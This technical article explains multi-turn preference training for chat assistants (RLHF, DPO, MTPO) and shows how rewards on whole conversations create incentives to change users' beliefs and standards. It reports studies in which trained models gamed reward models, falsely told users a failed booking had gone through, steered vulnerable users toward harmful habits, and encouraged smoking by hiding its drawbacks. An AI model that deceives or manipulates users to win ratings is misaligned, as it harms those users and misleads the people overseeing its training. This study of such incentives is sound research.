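# Training dialogue agents on whole conversations: the algorithms and the incentives they create to influence users

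## From rating single replies to rating whole conversations

Multi-turn preference training is a family of methods that adjust chat assistants using scores or comparisons of whole conversations. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare single replies and a language model learns to write more replies like the ones they preferred. Since 2024, researchers have published algorithms that extend RLHF by crediting an early reply for what it leads the user to say or do later. This training can help with things that single-reply ratings handle badly, such as asking a question before answering. It also makes the user's later behaviour part of what the training optimises.

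### Learning from single replies

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps. First, a developer teaches a language model to follow instructions, mostly by having it imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher numbers. In the later stages of training, developers now use both RLHF and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe checkable rewards as the standard for mathematics and code, but argue that preference-based reward models remain valuable for open-ended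 work such as counselling and fiction, where no program can verify a good answer.

As Lambert describes it, the training data typically comes from a rater who sees one prompt with two answers and marks which is better, often on a five- or eight-point scale that developers then reduce to a win or loss. The winning answer may still be wrong, because the rater only judges whether it is better than the other one.

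To turn wins and losses into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

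Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt.

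In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the language model under training is a policy, written $\pi$: a rule that gives probabilities to replies. The obvious goal for it would be the highest average score. In practice that goes wrong, because a reward model is accurate only on answers that resemble the ones it learned from, and a policy that chases the score soon leaves them behind. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's reply probabilities away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before this stage of training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the resulting objective as

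$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over replies sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy gives more probability to replies that the reference model would rarely give. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further training can move the policy from its starting point to increase reward.

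A policy's reward can keep rising while its answers get worse, a problem usually called reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues saw this when they trained a counselling model for 200 steps against a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward rose steadily, but on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health support conversations, the model's score peaked at 3.69 and had fallen to 3.37 by the end, and the share of replies that opened with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%.

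Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution: the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each reply, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers in a comparison share a prompt, so the awkward term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What remains is a loss that the policy can minimise directly:

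$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. Training widens the margin between them, with the largest corrections on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the match with RLHF as resting on an implicit assumption, and Lambert reports that DPO usually performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in direct comparisons. Developers still use DPO widely because it is much simpler to run.

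Single-reply training also uses long conversations. According to Lambert, developers commonly turn a conversation into many separate prompts, each containing everything said so far, and train the model on the next reply. The number of messages in the prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether training is multi-turn. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), instead distinguishes settings by whether the model's reply affects what the user writes next. It calls a setting interactive if the reply does, and static if the transcript is fixed in advance and the reply has no effect.

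### A conversation as a decision process

Ordinary RLHF leaves out a standard part of reinforcement learning, the effect of an action on the next state. As Lambert notes, the model's answer does not determine the next prompt, so an episode is just one prompt and one answer. Restoring that effect gives a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of an agent that observes a state, takes an action, and reaches a new state as a result.

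Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, set it out for dialogue. The state $s_h$ at turn $h$ is the transcript so far, ending with the user's latest message $x_h$. The action is the assistant's reply $y_h$. The next state comes from the user response model $T(x_{h+1} \mid s_h, y_h)$, which gives the probabilities of the user's next message in light of the conversation up to that point. After $H$ turns the conversation stops, and a reward arrives for the transcript as a whole. Such a score for a whole conversation, or a comparison between two, is trajectory-level feedback, since a trajectory $\tau$ is one complete conversation with the turns of both parties. Its probability is a product:

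$$P(\tau) = \rho(x_1)\, \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(y_h \mid s_h)\, \prod_{h=1}^{H-1} T(x_{h+1} \mid s_h, y_h)$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of opening messages. Training changes only $\pi$. It leaves alone the rule by which users respond, but the policy picks the replies they respond to, and in that way it influences which conversations take place. With $H=1$ the factors for the user's responses disappear, and Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, treat single-reply RLHF as exactly this one-step case.

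Some systems pay out along the way as well. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains agents to pursue a private social goal in dialogue, assigns a reward to every completed utterance. Rewards at several points need adding up, and the sum from a given turn onward is the return. *MICA* (2026), a method for emotional-support dialogue, uses the standard definition:

$$R_h = \sum_{i=h}^{H} \gamma^{\,i-h}\, r_i$$

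The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward two turns away counts for 81% of its full value. At $\gamma = 1$, rewards count fully no matter how late they arrive, while $\gamma = 0$ credits each reply only with its immediate reward, as in single-reply training.

Most of the algorithms also use the Q-value, $Q^{\pi}(s_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}[R_h \mid s_h, y_h]$, which is the expected return after a given reply at a given point if the policy then continues as usual. It can't be calculated from a single transcript because it is an average over possible conversations, most of which never happen. The usual way to estimate it is to sample continuations of the conversation, called rollouts, to see where a reply leads. Gao and colleagues point out that language models make this easy on the assistant's side. A model given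 the same partial transcript twice produces two independent continuations. A real user can't return to an earlier turn and respond afresh, so the user's half of a rollout normally comes from a user simulator, a language model that plays the user.

The transcript also leaves out part of the situation. A person's next message depends on what they believe, want, feel and intend at that moment (the user state), and much of this never appears in writing. Li and colleagues add a hidden state to their formal model to represent the user's goals and the progress of the task. In *SocialRL*, the other party has a private goal that the agent cannot see.

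### Two reasons to leave single-reply training

Raters can find it hard to judge a reply without seeing what follows it. Lang and colleagues observe that people usually want a direct answer from a chatbot, but that when a request is too vague to answer well, asking for details may be better. A rater, they say, can hardly tell which is better without seeing how the user responds and what the assistant then does with the response. In their commercial example, opening with too high a price seems like a mistake by the seller, but it may be part of a sound plan to raise the final price.

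Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that such short-sighted ratings explain why assistants so often guess what a user means instead of asking. Their experiment tests something close to this. They took three small language models that could already ask clarifying questions, had each produce several candidate questions for the same query, and used DPO to train it to prefer the better ones. In one version, an off-the-shelf reward model trained on single-turn comparisons ranked the questions without seeing any later turns. In the other, simulated users answered each question, the assistant replied, and the questions were ranked by how many users got the answer they wanted.

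| Answer F1, all test queries | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Questions ranked on sight | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Questions ranked by what followed | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

F1 here measures the overlap between the answers the system gave and the answers the various users expected. The look-ahead ranking raised F1 by five to seven points over the starting models, while the single-turn reward model raised it only a little and lowered it on Llama 3. The look-ahead ranking had access to the correct answers and the reward model did not, so looking ahead may not account for the whole difference. Every pair also compared one question with another, so these results apply to choosing which question to ask, not to deciding whether to ask one.

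The other problem is that in single-reply training on a stored conversation, the earlier assistant turns come from another source, often an older model. In use, the model has to continue from its own earlier turns, including any mistakes and habits in them. Statisticians call this mismatch between training inputs and inputs in use covariate shift. The remedy is on-policy data, meaning conversations that the current version of the model has produced.

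Gao and colleagues measured the effect by training Llama 3 8B with DPO on the last reply of a conversation only. In both versions the model wrote the two competing last replies. The histories came from a dataset in one version and from the model's own talks with a simulated user in the other. GPT-4 then served as the judge, a person or model that scores a conversation from outside, and compared five-turn conversations by the trained model with those of the original. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won:

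| Source of the training histories | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 | 51.64 |
| The model's own conversations | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.68 |

The advantage grows from 0.6 points at the first turn to 3.6 at the fifth, as covariate shift predicts, because the conversation differs more from the stored histories as the model adds more of its own replies. The gaps are small, and a single win rate from 500 test conversations has a sampling error of about two points. Chance is a less likely explanation because two other training algorithms gave average gains of about three and four points in the same direction. However, the test used the same simulated user as the training, so the gains may come partly from the model having adapted to that user.

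Either weakness might contribute to a more general drop in performance in multi-turn conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that performance fell by 39% on average when the instructions arrived piecemeal over several turns. The models tended to make an assumption early and not recover from it. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes this explanation. It argues that the simulated users in that experiment didn't correct wrong assumptions, and that much of the lost performance returns when an intermediary model rewrites the user's messages to spell out the intent. The drop alone is therefore weak evidence that single-reply training is the cause.

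Training on multi-turn conversations does not fix a faulty reward either. Baldo and colleagues had their counselling model hold several turns of conversation with a simulated patient during training, instead of writing one reply to a stored history, and the reward hacking continued.

### One request scored both ways

An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of scoring can favor different replies. Its ambiguous word, "football", comes from Zhang and colleagues. A user asks who won last year's football championship. Half of the people who send this message mean American football and half mean soccer. The assistant can name the American football champions at once, or it can ask which sport the user means.

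A rater who sees only the first reply finds the direct answer complete and the clarifying question a little unhelpful, and scores the answer 2 and the question 1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the direct answer wins about 73% of such comparisons, so training makes the model guess more often instead of asking.

Suppose instead that the conversations run to their end, and each scores 3 if the user gets the right answer and 0 if the user gives up. The direct answer earns 3 with half of the users and 0 with the rest, so its Q-value is 1.5. The question leads every user to the right answer one turn later, so its Q-value is 2.7 at a discount factor of 0.9. A rater who compares finished conversations, one from each opening, also tends to prefer the question. Half the time both conversations score 3, and the rater is equally likely to choose either. The other half of the time the question's conversation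 scores 3 and the direct answer's scores 0, and the rater chooses the question's 95% of the time. Overall, the preference is again about 73%, now in favour of asking.

The result depends on the users as much as on the replies. The direct answer would have the higher Q-value if more than 90% of users meant American football, or if the discount factor fell below 0.5. The direct answer could also reach 3 every time if the assistant persuaded the soccer fans to care about the American result. A score based only on whether the user ended up satisfied rewards this persuasion as much as it rewards finding out what the user wanted. A gain in expected reward that comes from changing the user state in this way is a user-state incentive.

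An algorithm that learns from scores for whole conversations must estimate how much each turn contributed to the final reward, a problem known as credit assignment. MTPO, from Lang and colleagues, learns from comparisons between two whole conversations. REFUEL, from Gao and colleagues, uses pairs of conversations that share a beginning and then diverge. Other methods simulate the next few turns before scoring a reply, or divide one final reward among the turns that led to it. Another group differs in the source of its reward, which may be a simulated user's emotions, a personal profile, or what real people did after talking to a deployed assistant.

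## When a conversation's reward pays for changing the user

The agent has an incentive to talk soccer fans into caring about American football because its reply changes the user state, the user writes the next message in that new state, and the final reward depends on the transcript containing that message. The form of the objective therefore creates a user-state incentive, whether or not the developer intended one.

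### The path from reply to reward

Causal influence diagrams show such chains in a decision problem. The diagrams in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) have a decision node for the agent's choice, utility nodes for what training maximises, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow from one node to another marks a direct causal effect. One example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system can gain clicks by changing opinions, for instance by stirring up emotions that make the user's clicks easier to predict.

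They call this an instrumental control incentive. Let $D$ be the decision, $X$ the variable in question and $\mathcal{U}$ the total reward. Write $X_d$ for the value that $X$ would take under the decision $d$, and $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ for the reward when $X$ takes that value but the decision's other effects stay as they are. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

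$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\big]$$

where $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes when it decides. Put less formally, the incentive exists if it would matter to the reward how the agent influenced $X$, supposing it could choose that influence separately from everything else it does. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. In a conversation the path is

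$$y_h \;\rightarrow\; \text{user state} \;\rightarrow\; x_{h+1} \;\rightarrow\; \cdots \;\rightarrow\; \text{final reward}$$

A conversation contains many decisions. The usual way to handle this is to assume a fixed policy for the later replies, as the Q-value does.

The theorem uses only the arrows in the causal diagram, so researchers can apply it before training a model. But the arrows don't show how strong each incentive is, so the theorem can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that someone has to know the causal relationships first.

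### Three replies under three scoring rules

When an assistant can choose between several replies, the size of the reward for each one matters. In an invented example, a user asks for help with a grant application and doesn't mention who will read it. The assistant can write the application straight away, ask who will read it, or persuade the user that a rough draft is enough. The reward could be a rater's score for the first reply alone, a check of the finished application against requirements written down beforehand, or the user's own rating at the end.

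| First reply | Immediate score | Final task success | Final user rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Clarifying question | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Persuading the user that a rough draft is enough | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Each rule prefers a different reply. To see what training would do, take the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 0.5$ and the Q-value in place of the reward, which makes the factor on each reply's old probability $\exp(2Q)$. Starting from one third each, a single update gives:

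| Scoring rule | Direct answer | Clarifying question | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate score | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Final task success | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Final user rating | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

When user ratings are the reward, an update raises the average rating from 0.77 to 0.80 but lowers average task success from 0.57 to 0.55. After five such updates with the same Q-values, the assistant persuades 71% of the time and task success falls to 0.46. A developer who watched only the ratings would see steady improvement.

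Suppose that a user who still held the original standard would rate the rough draft 0.4. Then 0.5 of the 0.9 rating comes from lowering the user's standard, and without that change persuasion would finish last. The task-success rule also creates an incentive to change the user's state, because the clarifying question gets its 0.9 by making the user think about the readers and decide what the application should stress. Showing that a reward depends on changing the user therefore doesn't establish whether the influence is bad.

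### When the standard of judgement moves

The rough-draft case is awkward because the reply changes the standard by which the user later judges it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build this into the decision process. They give the person a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates events. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can move the person from one $\theta$ to another. The developer must then choose whose evaluation counts. Three of the eight objectives they compare are

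$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}, \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}, \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}$$

where each reward function scores what happens at step $t$. The real-time objective uses the person as they are at that moment, the final one uses the person they have become by the end, and the initial one uses the person who arrived.

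The main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. The first exposure scores −100, and once it has changed him, each further exposure scores 100. Under the real-time objective, converting Bob increases the total reward from the third step on. Under the final objective, it does so immediately, because the converted Bob also evaluates the step that converted him. The initial objective gives the agent no incentive to convert him. But if he already believes the theories at the start, it favors keeping him that way, even if he happens to recover his old views.

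Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction policy, which does nothing. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would under inaction. This is broader than an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. For example, an assistant rewarded only for correct code might leave its users less able to program, even though their ability is not part of the reward. A user-state incentive is the narrower kind, because changing the user has to be how the policy gains reward. The broader definition also depends on what "doing nothing" means, which Carroll and colleagues concede is hard to pin down in practice.

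### Four questions about a training method

These ideas give four questions to ask of any algorithm that learns from whole conversations:

1. Can the user's messages respond to the assistant?
2. Who scores the conversation, the influenced user or an outside judge?
3. Is the goal fixed beforehand?
4. How far ahead does the reward look?

If training takes the user's messages from a stored transcript and changes only the assistant's reply, nothing the model writes can alter what the user says next. With a simulated or live user, it can. Training on recorded outcomes can also reward changing the user, though less obviously. The users in a log were responding to the assistant they were talking to, so a reply that changed them gets credit for the change, even though no user responds during training. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat recommender systems trained on logged engagement like those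 trained against simulated users.

When users rate a conversation at the end, the conversation may already have changed how they judge it. Carroll and colleagues liken multi-turn training on such ratings to their final objective. They expect that objective to encourage influence even more than their real-time one, because it ignores how the user would have judged the conversation at earlier points. If an outside judge gives the rating instead, changing the user doesn't change the standard. The direct incentive is then to influence the judge, but the judge reads the user's messages, and a user who writes "perfect, thank you" makes the conversation look successful. The agent may therefore have to influence the user in order to influence the judge.

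Fixing the goal before the conversation starts removes the reward for swapping it. If someone records beforehand which sport the user meant, converting soccer fans earns the agent nothing. The agent can still gain reward by changing the user in pursuit of the recorded goal, as when a sales agent with a set target price changes what the buyer is willing to pay. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent maximising reward by his initial standard would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step scores −10 by the standard he then holds. Fixing the goal can also preserve a bad one. A therapy chatbot trained on what a client currently endorses may go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

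Looking further ahead has mixed effects. A long horizon makes slow kinds of influence possible, and it leaves time for influence that lowers the reward at first to raise it later, as with Bob. It can also expose damage. Clickbait wins the next click but loses the user's trust, and Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding it was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. The horizon depends on how much of the later conversation the score covers, not on how many replies the model chooses at once. Carroll and colleagues show that a recommender that picks one item at a time by predicted session length, and is repeatedly retrained on the results, converges under mild assumptions to the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find.

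### Teaching and clarifying also change the user

A tutor has to change pupils' beliefs to teach them anything. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason for building educational assistants and therapy chatbots. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) observes that people are social animals who depend on one another's influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, likewise do not want to prevent preference changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

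Penalising every change in the user would therefore also penalise good help. One objective that Carroll and colleagues compare does roughly this. It requires the person to develop exactly as they would have without the system, and in most of the paper's examples the only optimal policy under this objective is to do nothing.

The mathematics also can't distinguish good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues give an example with the same structure as Bob's case, in which a digital trainer nudges a tired person to exercise and the person, now energised, is glad of it. Many readers who objected to Bob's conversion will be more comfortable with the trainer. Any distinction between the two cases has to come from outside the reward and the transition probabilities.

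Many proposals look at how the influence works. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews definitions based on covertness, meaning that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Covertness is hard to measure, because people can be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it changed them may itself lead them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. The rough draft example shows why, since the user can see that the assistant is arguing for less work but not that training favored the argument because it raises ratings. Whether that influence counts as covert depends on which of these facts the user needs to know.

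Another test is whether the influence goes through the person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts persuasion as rational only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny, and defines manipulation as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy. A judge can check some of this by looking for false claims and missing facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the boundary remains disputed. A definition that covers every appeal that bypasses reasoning may also cover a harmless story that appeals to emotion. The word "deliberately" is also hard to apply, since a trained model may influence people without any human having intended it. Carroll and colleagues (2023) propose treating a system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, but there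 is no agreed way to establish that for a language model.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which concerns robots that adapt to their users, argues that evaluators must judge influence against the user's own goals, not just detect it. That test would count against the rough draft if the user wanted the grant, and in its favour if the user mainly wanted the evening off. But someone who objects to secret influence will object to it even when its purpose is good. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), for example, gives chatbots the same instructions to steer people secretly, some towards harmful ends and some towards helpful ones such as healthy coping strategies.

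Other criteria compare outcomes. One definition in the 2023 paper says an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. If the baseline is the person's starting state, all learning becomes suspect, so some researchers try to estimate how the person would have changed anyway. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, and suggests a human tutor as a possible comparison in education. The size of a shift is a rough guide to harm at best, because a good course can change someone's ambitions entirely and a slight shift may be enough to sell them a bad loan.

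The most cautious proposal, from Carroll and colleagues' work on changing reward functions, asks every version of the person to agree. A policy $\pi$ passes if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the inaction policy. Their example of a pass is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher all think that either career beats staying stuck, so the system may encourage either one. The test protects Bob from conversion, but it forbids the trainer's nudge as well, because the tired person would rather have been left alone.

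### From an incentive to a behaviour

Training may not produce a behaviour even if the objective rewards it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would pick it up more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does it. Limited data, too little training or a local optimum can stop a model from pursuing an incentive. A policy that learns from its own conversations also has to try a reply before training can reinforce it. The three-reply example made this easy by giving each reply a starting probability of one third. If persuasion instead started at one in a million and the clarifying question at one in two, persuasion would need about 66 exact updates under user ratings to become as likely as the clarifying question. An algorithm that learns from samples might never sample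 persuasion.

Changing the algorithm can determine whether a learner acts on an incentive, even when the reward stays the same. Krueger and colleagues built a small prediction task in which a deliberately bad guess about one quantity made another quantity easier to predict later. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not adopt this strategy. When the researchers added an outer loop that periodically copied the best-performing learners over the worst, the learners often did. The outer loop compared results over a longer period, so it could favour learners whose earlier guesses had improved their later results.

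Language models have learned to act on incentives of this kind in simulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in conversations of one or two turns. They note that the model might not have learned to game the ratings, since it had already had safety training and could find better-rated replies only by random sampling, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, the booking tool failed when the assistant tried to book a ticket, and users tended to give bad ratings if they heard about the error. The trained assistant often claimed that the booking had gone through, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip.

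Casting doubt on the trip changes what the user wants, unlike the lie about the booking, which exploits what the user can't see. The clearest incentive to change the user appeared in another setting, where users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the assistant learned to encourage users to try it by leaving out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic, and a simulated user may be easier to sway than a person. In their simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to manipulate users even when only 2% were open to it. It recognised those users from their background information and encouraged their harmful habits, while behaving normally with nearly everyone else.

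## Learning from comparisons between two whole conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg, Lang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), which learns only from judgments of which of two finished conversations is better. Nobody rates the individual replies, so the algorithm has to estimate how much each one contributed to the result. The comparison covers the whole transcript, so the user's messages count too.

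### From one comparison to a value for every reply

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy holds two separate conversations from the same starting context, such as a topic to teach. A user simulator plays the other party in both.
2. A preference model reads the two finished transcripts and outputs the probability that the first is better.
3. A value model, a second network that trains alongside the policy, uses these results to estimate at each turn how likely the conversation is to win.
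4. An update makes the replies that raised this estimate more probable and the replies that lowered it less probable.

Shani and colleagues first train the preference model on stored comparisons, then leave it fixed. Unlike a reward model, it takes both transcripts as input and doesn't have to score each one separately. This helps when preferences are cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* that preferences averaged over a population are often cyclic.

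For example, suppose three raters compare a tutor who lectures, one who sets quizzes and one who tells stories. The first rater ranks them in that order. The second prefers quizzes, then stories, then lectures, and the third prefers stories, then lectures, then quizzes. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer lectures to quizzes, two prefer quizzes to stories, and two prefer stories to lectures. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this cycle, because each style would need a higher score than the next one in it.

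With circular preferences there may be no best style to find, so MTPO looks for a policy that no other policy beats:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a conversation by $\pi$ wins against one by $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. Both players face the same game, so at equilibrium they can use the same policy, and each wins half the time. In the tutoring example, the equilibrium is to use each style a third of the time. This mix wins half of its comparisons against any opponent, whereas a tutor who always lectures loses two thirds of the time to one who always tells stories.

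The Q-value has to change as well, since a conversation now wins or loses only against another conversation. Shani and colleagues define it, in the notation used so far, as

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[P(\tau \succ \pi') - \beta \sum_{i=h}^{H} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)[s_i] \;\Big|\; s_h, y_h\Big]$$

The first term is the chance that the finished conversation $\tau$ beats a conversation by the opponent $\pi'$. The second is the KL penalty for this turn and the remaining ones. During training, the opponent is the current policy, which is called self-play.

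The opponent's conversation starts from the opening, even when the Q-value concerns the eighth turn. Shani and colleagues admit that this looks peculiar. They start there because a reply may be the best one available in a lesson that has already gone wrong, and that lesson may still lose to one that avoided the trouble. REFUEL instead compares continuations that share the same beginning.

In practice, the value model assigns credit to each reply. Suppose it estimates the chance of winning at 0.5 before a reply and 0.7 after the student has answered. Ignoring the KL penalty, the reply gets credit for a gain of about 0.2. Because the value model's input includes the student's answer, a reply that wins over a reluctant student gets credit for doing so.

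### The update rule and its equilibrium

At each turn, the new policy combines the reference model, the current policy and the Q-value:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y_h \mid s_h) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)^{\beta\eta_t}\;\pi_t(y_h \mid s_h)^{1-\beta\eta_t}\;\exp\!\big(\eta_t\, Q^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(s_h, y_h)\big)$$

The first factor pulls the policy back towards the reference model, the second keeps it close to the current policy, and the third gives more weight to replies that lead to wins. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the step size and shrinks during training. This is a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method that here improves the objective with a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. Shani and colleagues prove that the difference between two policies' overall results equals a sum of differences at individual turns, so the algorithm can improve each turn separately and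 still make progress on the whole conversation.

When the updates stop changing the policy, it satisfies

$$\pi^*(y_h \mid s_h) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)\,\exp\!\big(Q^{\pi^*,\pi^*}(s_h, y_h)/\beta\big)$$

This has the same form as the exact solution behind DPO, with the chance of winning in place of the reward. It also magnifies small advantages. Shani and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.0025 to 0.1. At 0.01, if one reply's Q-value is 0.05 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is about 148 times what it was under the reference model. A way of influencing the user that wins only a few extra comparisons in a hundred could therefore come to dominate if training got close to the equilibrium.

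By their convergence theorem, the policy would eventually converge to the equilibrium. The upper bound on the KL distance between the equilibrium and the current policy is inversely proportional to the number of updates, so doubling the updates halves the bound. The guarantee applies to the latest policy, whereas some similar results apply only to an average of all the policies produced during training. The bound is larger for longer conversations and weaker KL penalties.

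The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for real training runs. With ten-turn conversations and $\beta = 0.01$, the bound after 50,000 updates, the number of steps in the experiments, is at best about 64. Training starts at the reference model, which is already within $1/(2\beta) = 50$ of the equilibrium. Worst-case bounds are often loose, so actual progress may be much faster. The proof also assumes exact Q-values and a separate table entry for every possible transcript. The version that trains language models estimates the Q-values with a network and leaves out the term that keeps each policy close to the previous one. Shani and colleagues argue that the KL penalty already provides enough stability, though they expect the missing term would help.

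They also test a variant, MTPO-τ, in which the conversations come from a blend of the current policy and the reference model. It has similar theoretical guarantees and did better in the experiments. They conjecture that a policy becomes repetitive as it trains, so its two conversations become nearly identical and it learns little from comparing them. Blending in the reference model keeps the conversations different, but it requires computing a second set of reply probabilities.

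### The same algorithm with a fixed reward

The main baseline is multi-turn RLHF, which Shani and colleagues derive from the same mathematics. It fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to comparisons of whole conversations, then uses the model's score in the Q-value instead of MTPO's chance of winning. The rest of the optimisation is identical, and multi-turn RLHF provably converges to the best policy for the learned reward with the KL penalty included.

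A reward model gives a transcript the same score throughout training, whereas under MTPO a transcript that easily won early on may lose later because the opponent has also improved. The preference model, however, doesn't change. If it overrates conversations with cheerful students, self-play can't correct that, and both copies of the policy will learn to exploit it.

### Education Dialogue

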